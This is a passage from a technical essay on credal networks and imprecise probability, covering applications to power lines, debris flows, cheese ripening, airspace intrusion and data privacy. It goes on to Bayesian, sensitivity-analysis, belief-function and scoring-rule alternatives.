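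The base rate matters more. A rate of 0.00027 per hour over three years amounts to about seven failures, yet the network treats it as exact. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate based on seven failures runs from about 0.00011 to 0.00055. If we put those two values into the first Bayesian network, the storm probability ranges from 0.009 to 0.044, more than six times the width of the published interval. (A confidence interval answers a different question from a range of means, but an operator relying on the storm figure would want to know about both sources of doubt.)

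Using exact base rates also makes the difference between the lines look established when the data barely support it. In the same storm, the older line's interval is [0.0285, 0.0366], entirely above the newer line's [0.0185, 0.0238], and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to age. But both lines share the same condition tables, so the whole gap comes from the base rates, 0.00042 and 0.00027, which correspond to roughly eleven and seven failures. If the two lines were equally reliable, chance alone would split eighteen failures at least that unevenly about half the time.

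The no-failure probabilities are less worrying individually, since they come from long weather records, but the way the graph combines them is a problem. It has no arrow linking either wind or load to any other condition, so it multiplies their probabilities as if a thunderstorm were no windier than any other hour. Suppose that strong wind accompanies half of all such storms, instead of 18 per cent. A storm with strong wind is then more common when the line is working, and the failure probability is at most about 0.012, even if every failure in such a storm involves strong wind. The whole published interval lies above this value.

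Adding the missing arrow would have a drawback too. The wind table would need a separate row for each combination of rain and lightning, and the intervals would widen because only two of the 40 failures happened in lightning without rain. Without the arrow, the intervals stay narrow because the network assumes independence.

Yang and colleagues tested the method by simulating a line with known failure rates for 10,000 hours. The rate was 0.005 per hour in adverse conditions, which held 30 per cent of the time, and 0.0001 per hour in normal conditions. Their interval for the adverse rate converged on the true value much faster than two kinds of confidence interval did.

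This shows that the estimate is sound when data are plentiful, but not that the narrow interval is reliable, because a range of means ignores sampling error. The number of failures in adverse conditions, expected to be 15, would typically vary by about a quarter through chance, but the interval's width is only about one fifteenth of the estimate. To compare the methods fairly, one would repeat the simulation many times and count how often each interval contained 0.005. The simulation also doesn't test the graph, because it has only two conditions.

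### Equations, records and an expert

A debris flow is a mixture of water and sediment that rushes down a steep channel. Antonucci's *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2008) describes a credal network for predicting debris flows in the Swiss canton of Ticino. The network also appears in Corani, Antonucci and Zaffalon's 2012 chapter. Unlike the power-line network, it has three kinds of input.

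- **Records.** A Swiss geographical database, through the imprecise Dirichlet model, supplies intervals for geology, land use, slope, soil type, and how much water the soil lets through or can hold.
- **Expert judgement.** Andrea Salvetti, a specialist in natural hazards, gave intervals for the width of the channel, the size of the grains, the branching of the streams and the amount of loose debris.
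- **Equations.** Formulas from hydrology determine the other variables. One formula gives the depth of water in the channel, for example, and a theory by Takahashi gives the thickness of debris that this water could set moving. Each such row of a table puts probability 1 on a single value.

The output is the thickness of debris that will move, which is the smaller of what the water could shift and what is lying in the channel. It falls into three classes, and "high" means more than 50 cm.

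Antonucci tried the network on six places where debris flows had occurred, using the local terrain and the heaviest rainfall expected once in ten years.

| Place | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.941 |
| 2 | [0.084, 0.087] | [0.263, 0.273] | [0.639, 0.652] |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.275 | 0.642 |
| 4 | 0.196 | 0.388 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.774 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.982 |

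The network gave "high" as its single answer every time, although at the fourth place "high" led "medium" by only 0.028. Antonucci explains that the probabilities are almost exact because the observations were detailed and the equations left little imprecision once enough of their inputs were known.

The narrow answers leave out any doubt about Takahashi's theory, because the network's tables treat it as certain. Antonucci notes that researchers still debate how debris flows start and cites a rival account. The power-line network similarly left out doubt about the base rate. The test was also weak because a flow had happened in all six places, so a network that answered "high" everywhere would also have passed.

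The grain size is often hard to establish. At the sixth place, the report of the event ruled out two of the five grain-size classes but left the other three possible. Antonucci represented this observation by adding a parent to the grain-size variable. Given the observation, the two excluded classes have probability zero and the other three share a vacuous credal set. The probability of "high" went from 0.982 to [0.949, 0.988]. The interval shows that the missing measurement hardly matters, so nobody needs to go back and take it. An exact figure would not show this.

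Antonucci then mapped a whole stream, the Acquarossa Creek, which has had eight recorded debris flows in 150 years. Laser measurements divided its drainage network into 6,310 cells, each four metres across. Takahashi's theory excluded 305 of them because their slope was too gentle or too steep for debris flows. For the other 6,005, the credal network amounted to about 500 Bayesian networks, few enough to run them all and get exact bounds.

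The resulting map shows a cell in grey if the network predicts the lowest class of risk and in black if it doesn't rule out a higher one. Black areas spread upstream as the assumed storm becomes rarer and heavier. Black covers both cells where the network predicts a higher class and cells where it leaves more than one class possible, so the map doesn't show how often the prediction was indeterminate. A planner would want to distinguish the two, since another field survey would help only where the prediction is indeterminate.

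Salvetti found the predictions acceptable. This is weak support because he helped build the network, so it may only be reproducing his judgement. That could still be useful, since a person would need a very long time to assess thousands of cells one by one.

### Averaging sources that disagree

In the debris-flow network, each source fills in different tables. When several sources provide information for the same table, the modeller has to merge them. *Unifying parameter learning and modelling complex systems with epistemic uncertainty* (Baudrit, Destercke and Wuillemin, 2016) extends the imprecise Dirichlet model to do this. Each source k provides an interval for each probability and has a weight sₖ. Each bound of the merged interval is the weighted average of the sources' corresponding bounds. Initial ignorance counts as a source with the interval [0, 1].

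Baudrit and colleagues apply a credal network to the ripening of Camembert. The network tracks a yeast, the lactose it feeds on and the smell of the cheese, day by day. It uses data from six ripening trials, two differential equations for yeast growth, and rules from cheesemakers. One rule is that cheese with plenty of lactose and little yeast most plausibly smells fresh. Baudrit and colleagues translate this into an upper probability of 0.2 for a Camembert smell and a lower probability of 0.2 for a fresh one.

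They measured imprecision by the area between the lower and upper curves over the whole ripening period.

| Sources | Yeast | Lactose | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 18.62 | 105.38 | 20.91 |
| Trials and equations | 11.37 | 71.06 | 13.77 |
| Trials, equations and experts | 11.03 | 71.32 | 10.99 |

Adding the equations reduced the imprecision in each column by between 32 and 39 per cent, and adding the experts' rules reduced the remaining imprecision for the smell by a fifth. The small changes for yeast and lactose in the last row are probably noise from the random sampling that Baudrit and colleagues used to compute the bounds. The experts' rules concern only the smell, which depends on yeast and lactose but doesn't influence them.

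They take the shrinking areas as evidence that adding information reduces imprecision. But with this formula, the width of the merged interval is a weighted average of the sources' widths, so adding any source with an interval narrower than the current one reduces the width, even if that source is wrong.

Their introductory example, about telling softwood from hardwood by cellulose content, shows the danger. For wood with 60 per cent cellulose, the only measured sample is softwood. All the sources have a weight of 1.

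| Source added | Its interval for "soft" | Merged interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft sample | 1 | [0.50, 1] | 0.50 |
| First expert | [0, 0.50] | [0.33, 0.83] | 0.50 |
| Second expert | [0, 0.05] | [0.25, 0.64] | 0.39 |

The second expert is at least 95 per cent sure that such wood is hard, which contradicts the sample. Yet the merged interval becomes narrower, and it excludes what both sources suggest, containing neither 1 nor any value up to 0.05. An interval that spanned the sources instead of averaging them would have run from 0 to 1 and made the conflict obvious. Averaging is reasonable when the sources are rough measurements of the same thing, but an analyst should compare the separate intervals before merging them.

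### When one dissenting sensor is enough

Antonucci takes the opposite approach in a network built for the Swiss military to assess aircraft that enter a no-fly zone. The intruder may be a renegade planning an attack, an agent provocateur, a damaged aircraft or a pilot who has made a mistake. Several sensors report features such as the aircraft's type and height, and their readings may conflict.

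Antonucci argues that an exact model handles contradictory evidence badly. Suppose two sensors report on a yes-or-no question, with each answer equally likely beforehand, and each sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If one reports "yes" and the other "no", the probability of "yes" returns to 0.5, as if neither had reported anything. Antonucci instead lets each error rate lie anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent. When both sensors report "yes", the probability of "yes" is at least 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. When they disagree, the range for that probability dilates to [0, 1].

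The wide interval does signal the conflict, but it depends on allowing an error rate of exactly zero. If the sensor reporting "no" could be infallible, "no" could be certain, and the same is true of "yes". Even with nine sensors reporting "yes" and one reporting "no", the interval is still [0, 1], so a single faulty sensor can cancel all the others. If every error rate lies between 5 and 10 per cent instead, two disagreeing sensors give [0.32, 0.68], while nine against one makes "yes" practically certain. Few sensors are infallible, so a small positive lower limit on the error rate would be more realistic and more useful.

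In a simulated test, an agent provocateur flew a helicopter very low without sending an identification code. The network gave "renegade" an upper probability of zero and also rejected "mistake", but it left both "provocateur" and "damaged" as candidates. When Antonucci assumed better height sensors, only "provocateur", the correct answer, remained. A commander could use such results to decide which sensors are worth improving.

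The zero that rules out an attack deserves scrutiny. An exact calculation can produce an upper probability of zero only if the tables contain zeros, which here come from experts who judged some combinations impossible. This calculation was also approximate, because it used GL2U, whose bounds are not guaranteed. Antonucci acknowledges that the network was designed to match the military experts' judgements, and calls for deeper validation.

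### Intervals that hide the data

In all these applications, the intervals represent something the modeller doesn't know. Rocchi and colleagues instead use them to hide exact probabilities learned from private records.

The threat is a tracing attack, in which someone who has a person's details checks whether that person was in the data. If a network was learned from data on a hospital's patients with a certain disease, being in the data is enough to reveal the diagnosis. The attacker learns a second network from public records and computes how probable the person's details are under each network. If they are much more probable under the hospital's network, the attacker concludes that the person was a patient there.

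The attack works best on complicated networks learned from few people. Rocchi and colleagues cite an approximate rule in which success depends on the ratio of free probabilities in the network to people in the data. If the two numbers are equal, an attacker who accepts a 5 per cent rate of false accusations identifies about 26 per cent of the people in the data. With four times as many probabilities as people, the attacker identifies 64 per cent.

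If the hospital publishes a credal network, the attacker has to choose one member of it. Rocchi and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the member that best fits the public records. They prove that, for large samples, this attack is never more successful than an attack on the exact network.

They then simulated attacks on random networks of 10 to 50 variables. Each simulation had a population of 5,000, of whom 1,250 were in the private data and 2,500 in the public records. The published intervals came from the local imprecise Dirichlet model, with a larger s for more concealment. Attacks on the credal networks were less successful in most settings and never clearly more successful. Protection improved as s rose from 1 to 10 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 gave almost no further protection.

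Rocchi and colleagues suggest s = 1 or s = 10 as a reasonable balance between privacy and usefulness. They measured only the privacy, and say they are still evaluating the accuracy of the answers. The formula for the width gives some idea of how much usefulness is lost. A variable with three parents of three values each has 27 rows, so 1,250 records give each row about 46 on average.

| s | Width of a typical interval |
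|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

At s = 100, where protection levels off, a typical interval covers two thirds of the possible range. Even at s = 10, the imprecision could build up considerably in a query involving dozens of rows. The usual alternative is to add random noise to the exact probabilities, which keeps the answers as single numbers but may make them wrong without any visible sign. A credal network's bounds always contain the hidden network's answer.

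There is a more basic problem with the concealment. Rocchi and colleagues warn that the publisher must keep s secret, because anyone who knows it can work out the original counts. But an attacker can recover the exact probabilities without knowing s. Each interval runs from nᵢ/(n + s) to (nᵢ + s)/(n + s), so

lower bound / (1 − width) = nᵢ / n

which is the observed frequency. Take the interval [0.3, 0.4]. Its width is 0.1, and 0.3/0.9 gives a frequency of one third. If s is 1, the data were three cases out of nine, and if s is 10, they were 30 out of 90, but the frequency is the same.

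This agrees with their proof that an attacker can undo epsilon-contamination without any extra information, which is why they leave it out of their experiments. But the imprecise Dirichlet model's intervals are, as noted earlier, a special case of contamination, so the same method undoes them, and keeping s secret hides only the number of records.

The theorem and the simulations still hold for the attacker they describe, who looks for the member that best fits the public records. But an attacker can recover the hidden network with one division per interval and then attack it with full success. A publisher could make this harder by moving each bound outwards by a different random amount. The intervals would still contain the true frequencies, but they would be even wider.

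## Other ways to represent doubt about the numbers

Instead of using credal sets, an engineer who has inspected only eight pumps could keep a Bayesian network with single numbers and record their doubt about those numbers separately, either by putting a probability distribution over the table entries or by varying the entries to see how much the answers change. They could also use belief functions from Dempster-Shafer theory. Some philosophers object to sets of probabilities altogether, arguing that the aim of having accurate beliefs can never require them.

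### A distribution over the table entries

For a true-or-false variable, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet. For a coin, Beta(a, b) gives heads a weight of a and tails a weight of b, and each toss adds 1 to the weight of the side that came up. Under Beta(1, 1), every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while under Beta(100, 100), the chance of heads is almost certainly close to one half.

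| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the chance | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| Heads on the next toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads on the next toss, after one head | 0.67 | 0.502 |
| Heads on the next toss, after ten heads in a row | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With three or more outcomes, the Dirichlet works in the same way. A pump, for example, may be failed, worn or sound. A prior with a weight of 1 on each state and a prior with a weight of 100 on each both give every state a probability of one third. After we observe one failed, three worn and four sound pumps, the first prior gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.36 and 0.45, while the second still gives about one third for each.

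Many Bayesians think that such a distribution makes intervals unnecessary, since its mean is enough for a bet on the next toss and its spread reflects how much evidence there is. The spread also determines how much further evidence would be worth. If someone can bet on either side of the coin, winning or losing £1, the expected gain is zero. Seeing a practice toss first would raise it to 33p under Beta(1, 1), but to only half a penny under Beta(100, 100). Free evidence never has a negative value under this approach, so it avoids the problem, created by dilation, of paying to avoid information.

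In a network, each table row gets its own distribution. If these distributions are independent, the answer for the next case depends only on their means, because the product formula takes one entry from each table. With the midpoints of the intervals as means, the network of X0, X1 and X2 gives x0 a probability of 0.48 when both children are true. The same means would give the same figure whether the tables came from five cases or five thousand, so judging how firm it is also requires looking at the distributions.

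### Where the second distribution comes from

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, applies the Bayesian argument to a "mystery coin", about which we know only that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The probability of heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely each one is. We have no reason to favour any of them, so the weights should be even and the average is 0.5. Joyce objects that someone who settles on 0.5 acts "as if he has some reason to rule out" the other chances, but an even distribution over the chances rules out none of them.

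A better objection is that the distribution needs a justification. Symmetry between heads and tails supports 0.5 for the next toss, but many distributions are symmetric, so symmetry alone doesn't justify choosing one of them.

| Distribution over the chance | Heads next | Heads again, after one head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Even between 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
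| Half on 0.05, half on 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The evidence about the mystery coin doesn't favour any row, although the rows lead to very different rates of learning. Adding a third distribution, over the possible second ones, doesn't help, because the result is just another distribution over the chance of heads. For example, an even mixture of Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) gives two heads a probability of 0.29, but the modeller would have to justify the even mixture. A modeller who can defend only the symmetry could admit every symmetric distribution on the range. The probability of heads on the next toss would then be exactly 0.5, and the probability of two heads would have an interval of [0.25, 0.45].

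Carr (2019) replies in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that sets of probabilities face the same charge of arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them. Carr proposes instead that people have exact probabilities and are uncertain about what they ought to believe. The charge is fair, since the imprecise Dirichlet model needs a value for s, and the engineer with the suspect batch of pumps had to pick a starting limit. Still, a set usually requires fewer unsupported choices. For the three pump states, the imprecise Dirichlet model needs one number, while a single Dirichlet prior needs three.

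### Changing the entries of an exact network

A sensitivity analysis starts from an exact network and measures how much an answer depends on each entry. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) describes the one-way version, in which the analyst varies one probability at a time and observes the effect on the output. In the X0 network, with every entry at its midpoint, the probability of x0 given x1 and x2 is 0.48. The table shows how this probability changes when one entry moves across its interval and the other four stay at their midpoints.

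| Entry varied | Its interval | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(x0) | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.30, 0.63] |
| P(x1 given x0) | [0.3, 0.4] | [0.44, 0.51] |
| P(x1 given not x0) | [0.1, 0.2] | [0.41, 0.58] |
| P(x2 given x0) | [0.5, 0.6] | [0.46, 0.50] |
| P(x2 given not x0) | [0.7, 0.8] | [0.46, 0.50] |

When all five entries vary together, the interval is [0.19, 0.77], as before. This is the right interval for someone who has to rely on the answer and trusts none of the entries exactly. The one-way results are more useful for deciding what to study next. They suggest studying P(x0), and fixing it at 0.35 would shrink the full interval to [0.34, 0.65]. It would be a mistake to report [0.30, 0.63] as the total uncertainty, because that interval is calculated by holding four doubtful entries fixed.

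One-way analysis is also much cheaper than computing credal bounds. If we write a for P(x0), the answer in the first row is

0.1925a / (0.1125 + 0.08a)

According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012), the answer is always a ratio of two linear functions like this one, with at most three constants to find. Two passes through the network give the constants for every entry at once. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) adds that the function must lie between two hyperbolas through the starting point. In terms of odds, this limit means that changing an entry can't multiply the answer's odds by more than it multiplies the entry's own odds. Raising P(x0) from 0.35 to 0.50 reaches the limit, since it multiplies both odds by 1.86.

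For a variable with three or more values, the formula requires an extra assumption. If one probability in a row rises, the others must fall, and the standard method shrinks them in proportion. If the first entry in a pump row of (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) rose to 0.28, the row would become (0.28, 0.32, 0.40). This keeps the ratio of "worn" to "sound" fixed, which is convenient, but the engineer may have no evidence for that assumption, and a credal set does not require it.

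Varying one entry at a time can also miss a large effect. Suppose two independent coins each have a chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, and the analysis starts with both at 0.5. If either chance changes alone, the probability that the coins match stays at 0.5, so the analysis shows no sensitivity. But if both chances rise to 0.9, the probability of a match is 0.82, and if one rises to 0.9 while the other falls to 0.1, it is 0.18. Varying several entries together avoids this problem, and varying all of them together across their full ranges gives the credal network's bounds.

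An *uncertainty analysis* also varies all the entries, but draws their values at random. If we draw each of the five X0 entries evenly from its interval, independently of the others, the answer lies between about 0.30 and 0.65 nine times in ten. Random draws rarely combine the five worst values, so the results seem to vary less than the bounds allow. Such experiments led some researchers to suggest that Bayesian networks are insensitive to errors in their numbers, but *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* considers the evidence inconclusive. The results also depend on the distributions used for the draws, which need the same justification as any other distribution over the entries.

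Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, ask what changes to the tables would make the answer satisfy some condition, and which of those changes would disturb the joint distribution least. Suppose a doctor will treat a patient if the posterior probability of x0 is at least one half. Raising P(x0) from 0.35 to 0.37 would be enough, whereas changing P(x2 | not x0) alone would mean reducing it to 0.69, which is outside its interval. If a change of 0.02 in one entry would reverse the decision, an analyst may not need bounds to know that the decision is fragile.

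### Belief functions

A belief function puts weight on sets of outcomes, so evidence can support "failed or worn" without favouring either. The belief in an event is the total weight on sets inside it, and its plausibility is the total weight on sets that overlap it. If we read these as lower and upper probabilities, every belief function defines a credal set.

Many of the credal sets in earlier sections have this form. For the eight pumps, with s = 2, the weights are 0.1 on "failed", 0.3 on "worn", 0.4 on "sound" and 0.2 on all three together. Failure then has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.3, the same interval as before.

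Belief functions can't represent every credal set. Suppose three outcomes each have the interval [0.2, 0.4]. Each outcome needs a weight of 0.2. Any two outcomes together have probability at least 0.6, so each pair needs a further 0.2 of its own. These weights add up to 1.2, so the set of all three would need a weight of −0.2 to bring the total to 1, but weights can't be negative. Sangalli and colleagues give a condition which implies that, with three outcomes, a belief function can match the intervals only if all six bounds add up to at least 2. Here they add up to 1.8. Belief functions also can't represent the credal set of the two pump experts, who disagreed about failure but agreed that "worn" was more likely than "sound", because a belief function only limits the probabilities of events.

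The two theories differ more in how they combine evidence. Suppose two independent sensors report on a machine, and each report gives weight 0.4 to "sound", 0.3 to "faulty" and 0.3 to "either". Dempster's rule pairs each set from one sensor with each set from the other, multiplies their weights and assigns the product to their overlap. Contradictory pairs have a total weight of 0.24. The rule discards that weight and divides the remaining weights by 0.76, which gives an interval of [0.53, 0.64] for "sound".

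With credal sets, each sensor's report becomes the interval [0.4, 0.7]. We pick an exact probability from each, combine the two by multiplying and rescaling, and repeat for every pair. Two values of 0.4 give 0.31 and two of 0.7 give 0.84, so the combined interval is [0.31, 0.84]. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* requires any method of combining credal sets to include all these results, and rejects Dempster's rule because it doesn't.

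Dempster's rule seems to have an advantage, however, when a sensor has no information. Suppose we add a third sensor that puts all its weight on "either". Dempster's rule leaves the interval at [0.53, 0.64], while combining member by member widens it to [0, 1], because the third sensor's probability could be anything. We need the wider interval if the third sensor has an exact probability that we haven't seen. But if it has no information, it is hard to see why adding it should cancel what the other two reported.

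Learning an observation is a special case of Dempster's rule in which the second source puts all its weight on what happened. In the example of the three prisoners, one of whom will be executed, the weights are one third on "A will be executed and the guard names either B or C", one third on "B will be executed and the guard names C" and one third on "C will be executed and the guard names B". When the guard names B, the second possibility drops out and A's probability of execution becomes 1/2, whereas updating each member of the credal set gives [0, 1/2]. Dempster's rule avoids dilation here, but it exposes A to a sure loss, as did the earlier rule that gave 1/2 whatever the guard said.

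### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happens. With the Brier score, someone who forecasts rain with probability q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest only when q = p. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.28 for reporting 0.8. A rule under which honesty is always the one best policy is *strictly proper*.

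Joyce and other philosophers use such scores to measure how close a belief is to the truth, and try to derive all the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy. If they are right, and sets of probabilities are sometimes rational, a comparable score should exist for sets. But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued, strictly proper scoring rule exists for lower and upper probabilities.

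Schoenfield's related proof supposes that a rule for scoring accuracy gives the interval [0.05, 0.95] a penalty of x if the coin lands heads and y if it lands tails. The Brier penalties for heads run continuously from 0 to 1, so some exact forecast q also gets x for heads. Its penalty for tails is q². If y is larger than q², the exact forecast is never worse than the interval and sometimes better, so nobody should hold the interval. If y is smaller, nobody should hold the exact probability q, even if they know that q is the coin's true chance. The rule avoids ruling out either one only if y equals q², but then the interval is exactly as accurate as q however the coin lands. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to require the interval.

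Scoring sets with something other than a number, as Joyce has suggested, doesn't avoid the problem. In this example, heads and tails have the same interval, so Schoenfield argues that the interval must score equally well whichever way the coin lands, as must 0.5. If one scored better than the other when the coin landed heads, it would also score better when the coin landed tails. If neither scores better, accuracy can't require 0.5 even for a coin we know to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who want accuracy to explain why we should assign 0.5 to a fair coin must deny that such intervals are ever rational.

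A tie would also let someone switch between 0.5 and the interval at will. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, find this unacceptable and propose a different account of accuracy that never allows an arbitrary move from an exact probability to an imprecise one, though it can allow the reverse.

### Replies to the accuracy argument

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler drop the requirement that rational people regard their own beliefs as the only rational ones. Giving up continuity doesn't help, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere, and neither does allowing infinite penalties. Without that requirement, scores exist, but every plausible one treats a set of probabilities as if it were a single number within its range. If that number is the midpoint, the set [0, 1] and the single probability 0.5 both get a Brier penalty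 of 0.25 whatever happens.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler can accept this because they think imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the evidence for them is very different. This answer is convincing unless one expects accuracy to explain everything about rational belief, as Joyce does. Like Elga's argument, the theorems matter least to a modeller whose bounds enclose an unknown exact probability.

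Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, argues that a good score should let some sets always lose to others. A wide interval does well at avoiding error and a narrow one does well at pinning down the truth, and people may reasonably weigh these aims differently. Konek's score is a weighted average of the penalties for the interval's most accurate and least accurate members. With a weight of 0.7 on the most accurate, the interval [0.3, 0.7] gets

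0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

whichever way the coin lands. This beats the 0.25 for an exact 0.5 and the 0.30 for [0, 1]. With a weight of 0.5 or less, only exact probabilities remain unbeaten.

But the evidence no longer affects the interval's width. Someone with a weight of 0.7 would do better with [0.3, 0.7] than with 0.5 even after a million tosses, half of them heads, when the imprecise Dirichlet model would give a very narrow interval around 0.5. They could reduce the weight as the tosses accumulate, but then how much they care about avoiding error would depend on the evidence. Konek's result shows that some reasonable-looking scores favour intervals, but not that scarce evidence calls for them. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* similarly finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision.

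Interval forecasts are already scored in practice, but the intervals are for quantities rather than probabilities. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how a US forecasting project scored predictions of COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Modellers submitted an interval for each quantity. The penalty was the interval's width plus a multiple of the distance by which the true value fell outside it. For an 80 per cent interval the multiple is 10, so a forecast of 800 to 1,200 admissions gets a penalty of 400 if it contains the true number and 900 if the true number is 1,250. A modeller with one exact distribution gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its 10th and 90th percentiles, so the intervals describe uncertainty about the number of admissions and needn't involve any doubt about probabilities.

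An ordinary score can also be used to recover a set of probabilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider all the exact forecasts that a person's decision rule would allow under a strictly proper score. Suppose a coin comes from a factory that makes only two kinds, with chances of heads of 1/4 and 3/4. E-admissibility allows a forecast if it is best for some member of the set, so it allows exactly 1/4 and 3/4. Maximality also allows everything in between. Gamma-maximin, which minimises the worst expected penalty, allows only 0.5 under the Brier score, and about 0.58 under another strictly proper score. The method depends on people listing every forecast they would accept, because the score applies to one exact forecast at a time and gives them no reason to mention the rest.

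*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) adds chance to the score to give forecasters an incentive to report their true set of probabilities. The forecaster gets a share of what a decision-maker earns by acting on the forecast. To act, the decision-maker has to turn the reported set into a single probability. If the forecaster knows the method in advance, reporting that single probability earns them just as much as reporting the set. So the decision-maker announces only that they will average the set's extreme points, using weights drawn at random after seeing the report.

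Suppose the forecaster's interval for rain is [0.6, 0.8], the score is the Brier score, and all weightings are equally likely. The decision-maker's draw turns an honest report of the interval into a single probability between 0.6 and 0.8, but leaves a report of exactly 0.7 unchanged. The forecaster judges each result by the weighting drawn, so the honest report always matches the forecaster's own probability, while 0.7 usually doesn't. The dishonest report's penalty is 0.003 higher on average, so honesty is strictly better. The impossibility results still hold, because they apply to a forecaster who has only the set, and here the forecaster must also use the decision-maker's weights to compare the two reports.
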